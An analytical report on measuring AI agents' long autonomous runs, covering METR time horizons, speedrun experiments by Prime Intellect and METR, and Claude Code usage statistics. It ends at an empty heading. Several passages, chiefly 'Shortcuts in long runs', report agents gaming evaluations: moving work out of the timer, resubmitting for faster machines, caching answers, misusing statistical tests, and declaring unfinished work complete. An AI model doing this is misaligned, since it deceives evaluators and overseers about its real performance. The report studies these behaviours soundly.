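By late 2026, some estimates of the length of tasks models can complete, measured by how long a person would take, had reached the same range as the run times in launch claims, which makes the two easier to confuse. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, that the most powerful available models can independently complete tasks that would take a person 30 to 40 hours. Todd derived it from Anthropic's internal index of its models' capabilities. Ramp's run of Fable 5.1 lasted 38 hours, but that figure is elapsed time, and its similarity to Todd's estimate is a coincidence.

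### Why a large migration can be a short task

METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task. It applies the same rule to searching ten million words for specific items, because many people could each search a part of the text. The rule matters most for the claims about large codebases.

OpenAI's Gitea example passed one variable through 232 files and changed about 15 lines per file. Suppose, as a guess, that an engineer needs two hours to decide how to pass the variable, three minutes to edit each file, and an hour at the end to fix whatever broke. One person would need 14.6 hours, but a team could divide up the files, leaving about three hours of work that has to happen in order. Under METR's rule, the change is closer to a three-hour task than to a 14.6-hour one.

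If an agent gets each file in the Gitea change right 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all 232 right only about 10% of the time. A job like this needs very high reliability on short tasks, which a 50% horizon does little to predict. Kwa writes that some work is worth automating only if the chance of success is above 98%, because errors are costly and hard to spot. Errors in the Gitea change are easier to spot, since a compiler or a test would probably catch many of the files the agent missed.

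Most real migrations include some work that people can't divide among themselves. In the Bun port, every file depended on the guide that Sumner and Claude had worked out first.

Carlini's agents couldn't divide the work on the Linux kernel among themselves until he gave them GCC as a reference. So whether a job can be divided depends partly on the tools people build for it, and a job that counts as long now could count as short a couple of months later.

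The length of Stripe's migration in METR's sense depends on how much of the team's two months would have gone on decisions that affected the whole codebase. If those decisions would have taken a week, the migration was roughly a 40-hour task, which would be very impressive. If they would have taken only an afternoon, most of the two months would have gone on the sheer number of changes.

### How precise the horizons are

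METR's estimates are better evidence than the launch claims, but they aren't precise. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa writes that he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

The choice of tasks accounts for much of this. GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55% when METR changed task suites. Even on the original tasks, Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes when METR moved its tests to different software. METR attributes most such changes to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, and each of the two Sonnet 4.5 estimates is well within the other's uncertainty interval.

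The human times are uncertain too. METR leaves out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. But when someone gives up after five hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than five hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the failed attempts and got horizons 28–47% longer. That would raise Opus 4's horizon from 101 minutes to about 130 to 150.

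ErnestScribbler also tested what would happen if METR's human times were all too high or all too low by as much as one person typically differs from another. The horizons moved by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The work deserves some caution because it is a forum post and AI wrote nearly all of its code. Its main result agrees with Kwa, who also trusts the trend more than any single model's value.

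Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions the assumption behind METR's curve that a task gets harder for an AI by the same amount whenever the time a human needs for it doubles. Fithian instead estimated how difficulty rises with human time from data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and elsewhere it rose about as METR assumes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

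All the horizons in the table are above 30 minutes, so this has little effect on comparisons between them. It's a bigger problem for 80% horizons such as GPT-5's 25 minutes. If tasks of 5 minutes and 25 minutes are about equally hard for a model, a small change in its success rate could move its 80% horizon from one to the other.

### Long tasks, cheating and quality

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its 1.1 suite. The suite has only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of them, with estimates for the rest. Once an agent completes most of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to show where its success rate starts to fall. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the suite as nearly saturated. METR added the 16-hour warning in May, with its result for an early version of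 Claude Mythos Preview.

Cheating can affect a result more than a shortage of long tasks. An agent cheats when it passes the automatic check without doing the task, for example by finding the expected answer and copying it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got 50% horizons of 11.3, 71 and more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs with cheating. Presumably the lowest value counts those runs as failures and the highest counts them as successes. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, a far wider gap than any of the disputed statistical choices about the curve would produce.

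A launch claim has the same weakness when a company doesn't explain how it checked the result. An agent that works for 24 hours to make failing tests pass has a lot of time to find a way to pass them without fixing the code.

An agent's work can also be poor even when it passes tests without cheating. METR reports that agents' performance "drops substantially" when it judges their work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score. It also found in its original paper that agents did worse on messier tasks. METR's horizons are therefore probably too long as a guide to work that a customer could use without corrections. The Software Improvement Group's poor rating of the code for Cursor's browser suggests that launch demonstrations also overstate how much usable work agents can do.

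### Horizons outside the benchmark

METR's values also apply mainly to software. Kwa reports that horizons are fairly similar in maths, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where the model operates a computer by looking at the screen. He puts Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. METR's software horizons therefore don't help much in judging a claim like Mythos 5's week of genomics work.

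Even within software, how long a task takes a person doesn't always predict whether a model will succeed at it. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price should be a reasonable proxy for an engineer's hours, and Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why there is no correlation.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' estimated success rate on the company's own research work rose between March and October 2026, from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success depended at least as much on the type of work as on its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

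If the tasks are in the middle of each range, at about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, fitting a curve of METR's type to the two October figures gives rough estimates of 2.2 hours for the 50% horizon and 16 minutes for the 80% horizon. The March figures give 51 minutes and 13 minutes. By this estimate, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, while the 80% horizon rose by only three minutes.

The second result is shaky because it extends a curve from long tasks down to short ones. Kwa warns about this problem. METR's curve has only two parameters, so an agent that gets better at long tasks can get a lower 80% horizon even if it hasn't become worse at short ones.

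Naam reached a similar conclusion from OpenAI's and Google's figures. He puts the 80% horizon on real work at 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Because of that adjustment, the match with the rough estimate is partly luck. Benchmark horizons that forecasters had extrapolated from a general index of AI capability were 33 times longer than his figure for OpenAI and 41 times longer than his figure for Google.

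Part of this gap arises because METR times hired professionals who start with no knowledge of the code. Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might work up to ten times faster, so a job that an OpenAI researcher could finish in 16 minutes might take one of METR's professionals more than two and a half hours. This would reduce the gap for OpenAI from a factor of 33 to about three, and the gap for Google to about four. The extrapolation may account for some of the rest, since Naam says the longest 80% horizon on METR's own chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview.

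Still, Naam is right about what matters to users. A company that reads about a horizon of many hours and gives its agents jobs of that length will be disappointed, because its work is messier than the benchmark's tasks and its staff are quicker than METR's professionals. Launch claims of 24 or 30 hours could mislead it further, since they don't include a success rate.

METR has tried to make its tasks longer and more realistic. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) evaluates public models on skills that matter for AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and some that should take people far longer than any in the original suite. METR again had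 to estimate how long people would need for the longest tasks.

Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Among the more recent launch claims, a long time horizon on checkable tasks gives more reason to trust the results of a migration to Rust than those of Ramp's 38-hour run of Fable 5.1. A compiler and a test suite can check most of the work a migration produces. Ramp's run ended in recommendations, whose quality is a matter of judgement.

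### Is duration worth tracking?

Lou of Z.ai thinks autonomous work time may be the most important curve after scaling laws. This view has some merit, because a company can measure elapsed time with a clock. METR's 1.1 suite doesn't give reliable horizons above 16 hours, and timing people on tasks of several weeks would be extremely expensive.

Long runs also test abilities that METR's tasks mostly leave out. Kwa notes that all the tasks are self-contained and none involves going back and forth with a person, while most projects that take people months require them to work together. An agent that works on a real codebase for several days has to keep its notes in order, recover from crashes and deal with the consequences of its earlier decisions.

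But the claimed durations have so far been a poor guide to progress. Anthropic's figures rose from 7 hours in May 2025 to 30 in September, doubling about every two months. From there to Ramp's 38 hours a year later, the doubling time was more than two and a half years. Judged by these hours alone, progress would seem to have almost stopped in the autumn of 2025. METR's 80% horizons, however, rose from 25 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 to the four hours that Naam gives for Mythos Preview in early 2026. Some of that rise may come from the change of suite, but progress doesn't appear to have stopped.

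The claims also change as people repeat them. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, uses the 30-hour run to illustrate two years of progress, from a chatbot that couldn't look at a photo to a model that built a whole Slack-style app "with no human stepping in". According to Nolan's report, Anthropic had claimed "minimal oversight", which allows for some human involvement. Few readers would check, and people now use the 30-hour figure to judge how fast AI is improving.

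The more basic objection to duration is that a better model may finish sooner. In the pilot experiment in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same fine-tuning script. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight.

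Those hours are the people's working time, so the experiment doesn't show how long the agents ran, and METR published it as an unpolished note on a pilot with one task. But unlike the launch claims, it holds the job and the required result fixed. A company could do the same by giving its old and new models the same job and reporting how long each took to reach a set score. It could also give both models the same number of hours and compare their scores, as Z.ai nearly did when it published GLM-5.1's query speeds at several points in one run.

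The same problem applies to unattended time. Kwa doubts that an agent that asks for help half as often would take up half as much of a person's time, because a more capable agent will probably fail in more complicated ways that take longer to sort out. He writes that to know how much time an agent saves, researchers would have to measure how long people spend prompting it, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves.

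## Experiments by outsiders that ran agents for hours or days

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) compares 18 models on the same task and reports how far each had got after the first day. Companies that announce a long run rarely publish either kind of result. Prime Intellect ran agents 153 times on the same hardware, in one case for more than a week. It sells computing power and training services, so it benefits if customers believe that long runs on expensive chips are worth the money. But it made none of the 18 models, and it published the agents' logs.

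### Training a small model in fewer steps

The task came from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as efficiently as possible. On its best-known track, contributors compete for the shortest training time. METR counted 77 records on that track between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

Prime Intellect used another track, which counts training steps regardless of how long they take. In each step, the model processes a batch of text, and an algorithm called the optimizer adjusts the model's weights. Training ends when the model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting unseen text, falls below 3.28. The agents could change the optimizer and its settings but not the model or the data. Their starting script needed 3,290 steps, and the best human claim was 2,600.

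Each agent had a machine with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips and worked under these rules:

- It could see only its own folder, the training data and its Python tools. Its only outside connection was to the model itself, so it couldn't look up other people's solutions.
- Its instructions were to keep beating its best result and never to stop or ask for input. The harness repeated them if the agent got stuck.
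- To claim a result, it had to run the training eight times from random starting points that it couldn't change. The average loss had to beat 3.27859 instead of 3.28, a margin that makes a pass by luck alone roughly a one-in-a-thousand event.
- Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models, compared them after about 24 hours and continued only the most promising one.

The length of a run therefore depends partly on how promising it looked to Prime Intellect after a day, and doesn't measure how long the model could have kept working.

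The human benchmark isn't exact either. The contest hadn't yet accepted the claimed 2,600-step result, and no human had worked under the agents' conditions. The contest had accepted the starting script at 3,250 steps, but the script needed 3,290 to pass Prime Intellect's stricter test. If the 2,600-step method also needed 40 more steps, the gap between it and the starting script would be 650 steps.

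### What the extra days bought

Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists the best run for each model. The last two columns here follow from its figures.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Days | Steps saved on day one | Steps saved per day afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 280 | 37 |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 245 | 66 |
| Kimi K3 (Prime Agent harness) | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 165 | 75 |
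| Kimi K3 (Kimi Code harness) | 3,135 | 2,974 | 5.1 | 155 | 39 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 110 | 81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 130 | 23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 3,100 | 3,058 | 3.4 | 190 | 18 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 3,225 | 3,120 | 1.9 | 65 | 117 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 3,240 | 3,232 | 3.7 | 50 | 3 |

Fable 5 closed 41% of the gap on the first day and another 41% over the following 7.7 days, so stopping it after a day would have lost half of its progress. But the later progress took more compute. The first day used 192 chip-hours, or about 0.7 for each step saved, while the remaining days used about 5.2 for each step saved.

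Longer runs were not always better. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 3,042 steps in 6.1 days, while Opus 5 reached 3,045 after one day. Over its whole run, GPT-5.6 Sol did 963 experiments to Opus 5's 292 and used about 16 times as many tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol's run was twice as long, so it would have looked much better if both companies had announced only run length.

The daily rates are harder to compare between models. After the first day, Opus 5 saved more steps per day than Fable 5 did, but its run ended before the stage where Fable 5's progress was probably slowest. Qwen3.8 Max sped up after its first day, and Opus 4.8 slowed only a little, so a sharp slowdown after 24 hours isn't inevitable.

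Luck also affects the results, since two runs of the same model with the same harness were typically about 54 steps apart after 24 hours. Fable 5 and Opus 5 were 35 steps apart after 24 hours, so their order at that point could easily be due to chance. So could the 44-step difference between Kimi K3's two results, although the better one came from Prime Intellect's own harness and took a day and a half less.

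Choosing the best run also makes the first-day figures overstate what a customer should expect from a single attempt. If results after 24 hours are normally distributed, the best of three runs will on average be about 40 steps better than a typical one. This choice exaggerates the later slowdown too, since progress after the first day gets no such boost.

When Prime Intellect compared runs at the same number of experiments instead of the same clock time, the typical difference fell to 43 steps, and at the same number of output tokens it fell to 40. Comparing by clock time was slightly noisier than the other two methods.

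Most of the models found similar ideas, but the stronger ones were better at judging what their experiments had shown. Weaker models often rejected a whole family of ideas after one bad run, even though training results vary by chance, or blamed an idea for a crash in their own code. Stronger models repeated borderline tests and retried failed ideas when the rest of the recipe had changed. Late in its run, Fable 5 tested pairs of changes that had each made things worse alone, and retesting one earlier idea saved 31 steps. Kimi K3 removed two parts of an earlier record after a new change made them useless.

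This kind of work needs many hours, because an agent can't revisit a failed experiment until it has done many others. But even the best runs produced no fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect couldn't tell whether this was a limit of the models or of the contest, and it doubts the methods would carry over to training large models.

### The same contest with more human help

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, published in May, in which Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 worked on the same track for two weeks. They trained the small model about 10,000 times and used about 14,000 chip-hours, more than eight times as many as Fable 5's best run in August. Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 reached 2,950, both better than the human record of 2,990 at the time.

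Staff ran four versions of the set-up over the two weeks, rather than one autonomous run, and two of the versions continued from earlier results. They intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on the agents, but also when an agent broke the rules, concentrated too much on one method or needed a restart. The agents could read the contest's public proposals, so later versions could use ideas that people had published in the meantime. In the one version that required new ideas, neither agent improved on the baseline.

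Opus 4.7 often stopped despite its instructions, and in the first version it spent about 22 hours idle after stopping by itself. Once, 47 hours in, it said it had exhausted its options and sat idle for two and a half hours until someone told it to keep going. Codex hardly ever stopped and ran unattended for longer, but it could spend hours adjusting the same few settings. In the first version it had the worse result, having got down to only 3,296 steps when Opus 4.7 had reached 3,100.

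Opus 4.7 found Contra-Muon, an optimizer that became part of its best recipe, only because it downloaded the latest public proposals after a restart. Neither agent reliably checked for new proposals during a run.

GPT-5.5 took part in both experiments. In May, it reached 2,950 steps with the contest's published ideas and staff to restart it. In August, it worked offline without that help and reached 3,234 steps in 1.1 days, closing only 8% of the gap. The August run had far less time and computing power, which must explain some of the difference. But the agents in May couldn't improve the baseline with new ideas alone, so other people's ideas probably explain much of the difference.

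### Measuring a run in money

In July 2026, METR proposed measuring agents by cost. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which people would achieve the same improvement as the agent for the same money. Below that budget the agent achieves more, and above it people do. If people make steady progress, the horizon is the budget *H* at which

**agent's improvement from spending *H* = *H* ÷ human cost of a 1% improvement**

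Suppose people need $2,500 for each 1% of improvement, and an agent finds a 1.2% improvement for $1,000 and then nothing more, however long it runs. People would need $3,000 to match it, so its expenditure horizon is $3,000. A company should stop the agent at $1,000, before reaching that horizon, because further spending on it achieves nothing, and give the rest of the money to people. METR calls the $2,000 difference between the two amounts the cost saving.

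METR ran six agents on the time-based track of the speedrun, starting from record 78, which took 85.56 seconds. Each agent had up to five days and $10,000 to cover the model and chips, and could use 32 H100 chips at once. The harness prompted each agent to continue until it had used a large number of tokens, because agents often declare themselves finished before trying very hard.

To estimate the human labor involved, METR interviewed two of the contest's most prolific contributors, who recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together gave a 9.8% improvement. METR combined this with a language model's estimates for other records and estimated that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, or $2,500.

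The six horizons ranged from zero to $3,300:

- GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress during their runs, but it vanished when METR measured their solutions again. They had been chasing noise.
- GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and had a horizon of $2,300.
- Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster and had the longest horizon, $3,300.

The newer models kept improving as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, but each doubling of the budget produced roughly the same gain. Going from $4,000 to $8,000 therefore helped about as much as going from $400 to $800. Judging these runs by duration would give the later days full credit, even though they produced less improvement per dollar.

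The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If people needed $1,000 for each 1%, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall from $3,300 to $120. If they needed $10,000, it would rise to $14,400, which is more than METR planned to spend on the run. Opus 4.8 stays close to GPT-5.5 in all three cases, so the method is better for comparing models than for deciding when to hire a person.

METR probably underestimates how many hours people need to achieve a 1% improvement. Its estimate leaves out about 500 hours that one of the two contributors spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas, or 28 hours for each of his 18 records. If the other contributor spent as much time on this, the estimate would roughly double, and so would the best agents' time horizons.

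The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were good enough to accept, but these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. He described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs", but he liked GPT-5.5's reworking of how the program loads data, which the agent found by studying its own timing logs.

METR also checked whether the agents' improvements were new or came from their training data. When it started agents from a much older record, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and used some that people had found after that record. METR discarded those runs and started from record 78 instead, and none of the models then seemed to have learned the later records in training. Prime Intellect's agents could also have used published methods from their training data, since cutting off the internet doesn't remove what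 a model has already learned.

### Why money can be a better yardstick than hours

The cost of a run reflects several things that its duration does not. A day of METR's experiment could use 768 chip-hours, four times the 192 that a day of Prime Intellect's could use. Experiments accounted for about 70–90% of the cost of most of METR's runs, and a token count would also have left them out. Slower servers lengthen a run without raising its cost per token. When a thousand agents work in parallel, the cost includes the work of every agent.

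A company could easily get a longer run by spending more. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) studied agents that build whole programs. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a multi-agent run that lasted many hours cost about $500 on average, compared with less than $20 for a run that ended when the agent stopped by itself. If a launch announcement included the cost of a long run, readers could ask whether the result was worth the extra money.

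The expenditure horizon has its own problems. Model developers set the prices, so a price cut can lengthen it without any change in the model. It also requires a score that improves fairly smoothly and a reasonable estimate of what people would cost, both of which would be hard to get for Rakuten's refactor or Cursor's browser. And it compares people working alone with agents working alone, although a person working with an agent may well do better than either.

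### Software projects with budgets of up to 60 hours

The speedruns have a single number to improve, but most software has to do many things at once. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) tested nine models on 69 projects of 5 to 15 requests each. In one project, the agent writes an interpreter (a program that runs code) for the programming language Lua, then updates it for four later versions of the language. The agent starts each request with the code it left after the previous one.

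Agents get two to four hours per request, or 10 to 60 hours per project, with a median of 16. Hidden tests check each step, and most also check that earlier features still work. A run counts as a success only if it passes every step.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, succeeding in 18.5% of its runs, though it passed 56.8% of individual steps. Every model failed all four of its attempts at 38 of the 69 projects. Agents passed 70% of the steps that followed a pass, but only 14% of those that followed a failure. Bad early code may have caused the later failures, or some projects may have been hard throughout. Zeng and colleagues haven't yet separated these explanations, which would require starting agents on later steps with correct code.

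The scoring is strict, so 18.5% understates how much useful work the agents did. For example, an agent asked to make a program faster must beat the speed-up of a reference solution. In 88% of the failures on such steps, the program gave correct output but wasn't fast enough.

Session length barely predicted whether a session would pass. When the same model both passed and failed the same step, its passing and failing sessions lasted about equally long. The agents also rarely ran out of time, with only 12% of failed steps coming within five minutes of the limit. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete without naming any problem. A harness that kept restarting these agents would produce much longer runs, but Zeng and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether it would also produce better software.

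The successful runs could be short, too. In one project, agents had to write a program that processes Ethereum transactions under 14 successive versions of the cryptocurrency's rules. Three of 36 runs completed it, each in 6.4 to 7.5 hours of the 28 allowed.

SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of 20 long jobs, gives agents 2 to 10 hours for work that experts estimated would take people 40 to 400 hours. An agent that completes even the shortest job has therefore done roughly a person's working week in ten hours or less. Most attempts fail, but the more ambitious launch claims are easier to believe as isolated successes.

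Desai and colleagues also found that runs that used more tokens didn't pass more often. They ranked the runs on each task by the number of tokens used. The fifth of runs with the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time, and the fifth with the most passed 8.3%. Some of the longest runs kept repeating the same actions. One agent made the same tool call 877 times in a row. In Claude Code, the pass rate fell from 41.9% to 3.2% as the longest string of identical calls grew.

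With one open-source harness, none of the 71 runs that compacted their history into a summary passed, compared with 8.9% of the others. Compaction may not have caused the failures, since an agent that is already struggling is more likely to fill its context window.

### Does the code get worse?

An agent can pass every test and still leave code that is hard to extend. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) measured this in *SlopCodeBench* by having 15 models repeatedly extend their own programs. The benchmark's 36 problems have 196 stages in total. At each stage, the agent gets a new specification and its existing code, but not its earlier conversation.

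Orlanski and colleagues track two kinds of decline. "Verbosity" is the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly long-winded. "Structural erosion" is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. They give each function a weight:

**weight = number of independent paths through the function × √(lines of code)**

Erosion is the percentage of a program's total weight that is in functions with more than 10 paths. Suppose a program has one function with 20 paths and 100 lines, and four functions with 5 paths and 25 lines each. The large function has a weight of 200 and the four small ones have 25 each, so erosion is 200 ÷ 300, or 67%. If the agent keeps adding special cases to the large function, erosion rises and the next change becomes harder.

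Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The agents' code was twice as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source Python projects. The human projects also got worse over time, but less often and by less. Agents instructed to write better code started with cleaner code, but it then declined at about the same rate.

GPT-5.5, which did best in this test, averaged six minutes per stage, or about half an hour per problem, and none of the agents worked for days. The results show what repeated extension does to code. It's a guess that a 30-hour run has the same effect, though a reasonable one for a run that keeps adding features, like Cursor's browser, whose code the Software Improvement Group rated poorly. A harness that regularly sets aside time for cleaning up the code might do better, but Orlanski and colleagues tested different instructions, not different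 harnesses.

### Shortcuts in long runs

In a speedrun for training an image classifier, agents often finished what they considered their legitimate work, were told by the harness to continue, and then looked for ways around the rules. For example, they moved work outside the timed part of the program or resubmitted the same program in the hope of getting a faster machine. People had to regrade the results to find the real improvement. Instructions never to stop make long runs possible, but they may also encourage this behaviour.

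How often agents take shortcuts depends greatly on the model. Desai and colleagues found at least one attempted shortcut in 13.8% of their 1,300 runs, and in 10.2% the agent submitted work that contained one. GPT-5.5 submitted such work in 26% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. None of the 132 submissions containing shortcuts received credit. The researchers could count only the shortcuts that left a trace.

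Prime Intellect had an AI monitor check its August runs every hour and ended the checks after hundreds of reports showed no cheating. But it had tightened the rules before those runs because agents in earlier experiments misused the statistical test. METR also moved the timer and the scoring out of its agents' reach after they tried to cheat on early versions of its task.

Zeng and colleagues tried to cheat their own tests before using them. In one attempt, a program for encrypting data stored its answers and returned them when an input was repeated. The test recorded a 194-fold speed-up for this program, compared with 38-fold for the legitimate reference solution. The researchers stopped this by changing the input every time.

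## How long agents run unattended in daily use

The agents in these experiments worked for hours or days largely because they were instructed to. In ordinary use, most agents stop within a minute. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, the median turn, from a person's message until the agent stopped, lasted about 45 seconds. At the average pace of the sessions Zhu and colleagues collected, that is enough time for one or two passes through the agent loop.

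Launch claims describe unusually long runs, so it's fairer to compare them with the longest turns in daily use. Anthropic reported that the 99.9th percentile turn duration, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes at the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Anthropic had already claimed runs of more than 30 hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 40 times the January figure.

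Both figures can be true. Out of a million turns, a thousand last longer than the 99.9th percentile, and a few of those could last 30 hours without changing that percentile.

Only the longest turns got longer. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was about as stable. Anthropic thinks this is to be expected in a fast-growing product, because new users give the agent less freedom. As new users keep joining, they could hide growing trust among existing users.

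The 99.9th percentile fell after mid-January. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suggests that this growth changed the mix of sessions and that people returning from holiday switched from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. If so, the figure can fall without the model getting worse. The newsletter Latent Space describes a rebound when Claude Opus 4.6 came out.

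### Why the longest turns grew

The increase was smooth across model releases. Anthropic argues that more capable models alone would have caused a sharp jump at each release. The company suggests that heavy users also came to trust the agent and gave it more ambitious tasks, while the product improved. A better harness can lengthen a turn without a new model, as Rajasekaran's did with Opus 4.5.

The explanation is plausible, but a smooth line is fairly weak evidence for it. Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, which spreads any jump over a week. Users might also take two months to discover that a new model can handle hour-long jobs, in which case the line would rise gradually even though the model caused the increase. Trust is hard to separate from capability because people learn to trust an agent partly by watching it succeed.

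Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* gives later data for two models separately. Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams, combined Claude Code usage records with GitHub data. For Opus 4.6, the 99.9th percentile stayed between about 70 and 100 minutes. For Opus 4.7, it started lower in mid-March, rose above 150 minutes as people first adopted the model, and settled near 90 minutes by late April.

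Jellyfish's numbers don't really support its conclusion that models like Opus 4.7 are increasing how long agents can run, since 90 minutes is within the range for Opus 4.6. The temporary spike seems more likely to come from enthusiasts trying a new model on their biggest jobs, which fits Anthropic's view that run length depends on users' behaviour as well as the model's capability.

Across all models, Jellyfish reports a median of 1 minute, a 99th percentile of 27 minutes and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. Its formula counts even a turn of a few seconds as one minute, so its median is consistent with Anthropic's. Its 99.9th percentile is about twice Anthropic's January figure. Agents may have worked for longer by the spring, but the difference may also arise because Jellyfish's data come from companies that use its software, which may work differently from Anthropic's users as a whole.

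Some of those 94 minutes were idle. In a small sample of the longest runs, Jellyfish found one agent that had been running for over three hours because it was waiting for an automatic build and test process, and another that was checking on something every ten minutes without producing any output. Jellyfish attributes most of the length of the longest user interface and data pipeline sessions to waiting. Work on login and security features had the least idle time.

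### What the long turns produced

Anthropic's headline figure includes no measure of success. Jellyfish did count commits, and found that turns in the longest 0.1% averaged 0.404 commits each, about 20 times as many as turns below the 90th percentile.

Jellyfish presents this as a sign that long runs are worthwhile, but the long turns almost certainly produced fewer commits per minute, since they lasted at least 94 minutes and a typical short one lasted about a minute. An average of 0.404 also means that at least 59% of the long turns produced no commit, though the user may have committed the work in a later turn. Long turns can still be worthwhile for an engineer who does something else in the meantime.

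Jellyfish also measured supervision, which it defines as the share of a turn's time in which a person is actively involved. This share was 30% or less in 83% of the longest turns, compared with 9% of the turns below the 90th percentile. The gap is partly arithmetic, because half a minute of typing is half of a one-minute turn but less than 1% of a 94-minute one. A 94-minute turn can also count as "low supervision" when a person is actively involved for 28 minutes of it.

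Long turns with low supervision added about 11,800 net lines of code on average, 11 times as many as long turns with high supervision. Jellyfish doesn't know whether people stepped in because the agent was going wrong or because those tasks needed less code. The low-supervision average is more code than the whole chat app that Sonnet 4.5 reportedly took 30 hours to write, so some of these turns probably added files that a program had generated.

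### More freedom and more interruptions

Anthropic found that people give Claude Code more freedom as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

These findings are compatible because approving and interrupting are two ways to catch the same mistake. If the agent is about to delete the wrong folder, a beginner who approves every command can refuse this one without having to interrupt, while an experienced user who has turned approvals off has to notice the command and stop the agent. Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

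Experienced users still let 91% of turns run without interruption. If each turn independently has a 9% chance of being interrupted, a four-turn session has a 31% chance of at least one interruption, compared with 19% at the beginners' rate.

Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. The auto-approval data cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These users may also have been unusually willing to trust an agent from the start. Following the same users over time would show how much each one changed.

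Claude also ends turns by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 human interruptions and 500,000 of Claude's own stops. Claude most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to clarify vague requests (13%), ask for missing passwords or access (12%) and get approval before acting (11%). People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). In 17% of cases, they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

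Users could prevent many of these stops by writing a good specification, which settles some of the choices in advance, and by arranging access before the run starts. Long turns may therefore reflect the user's preparation as much as the model's capability.

An agent that never asked questions would also have longer turns, and would look more autonomous even if it guessed wrong. Anthropic considers Claude's questions a useful form of oversight, but warns that Claude may ask unnecessary ones or fail to stop when it should.

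Approving each step also becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. When Anthropic's customers used Claude through its API, people had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds because Claude classified the calls and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

### How much the user matters

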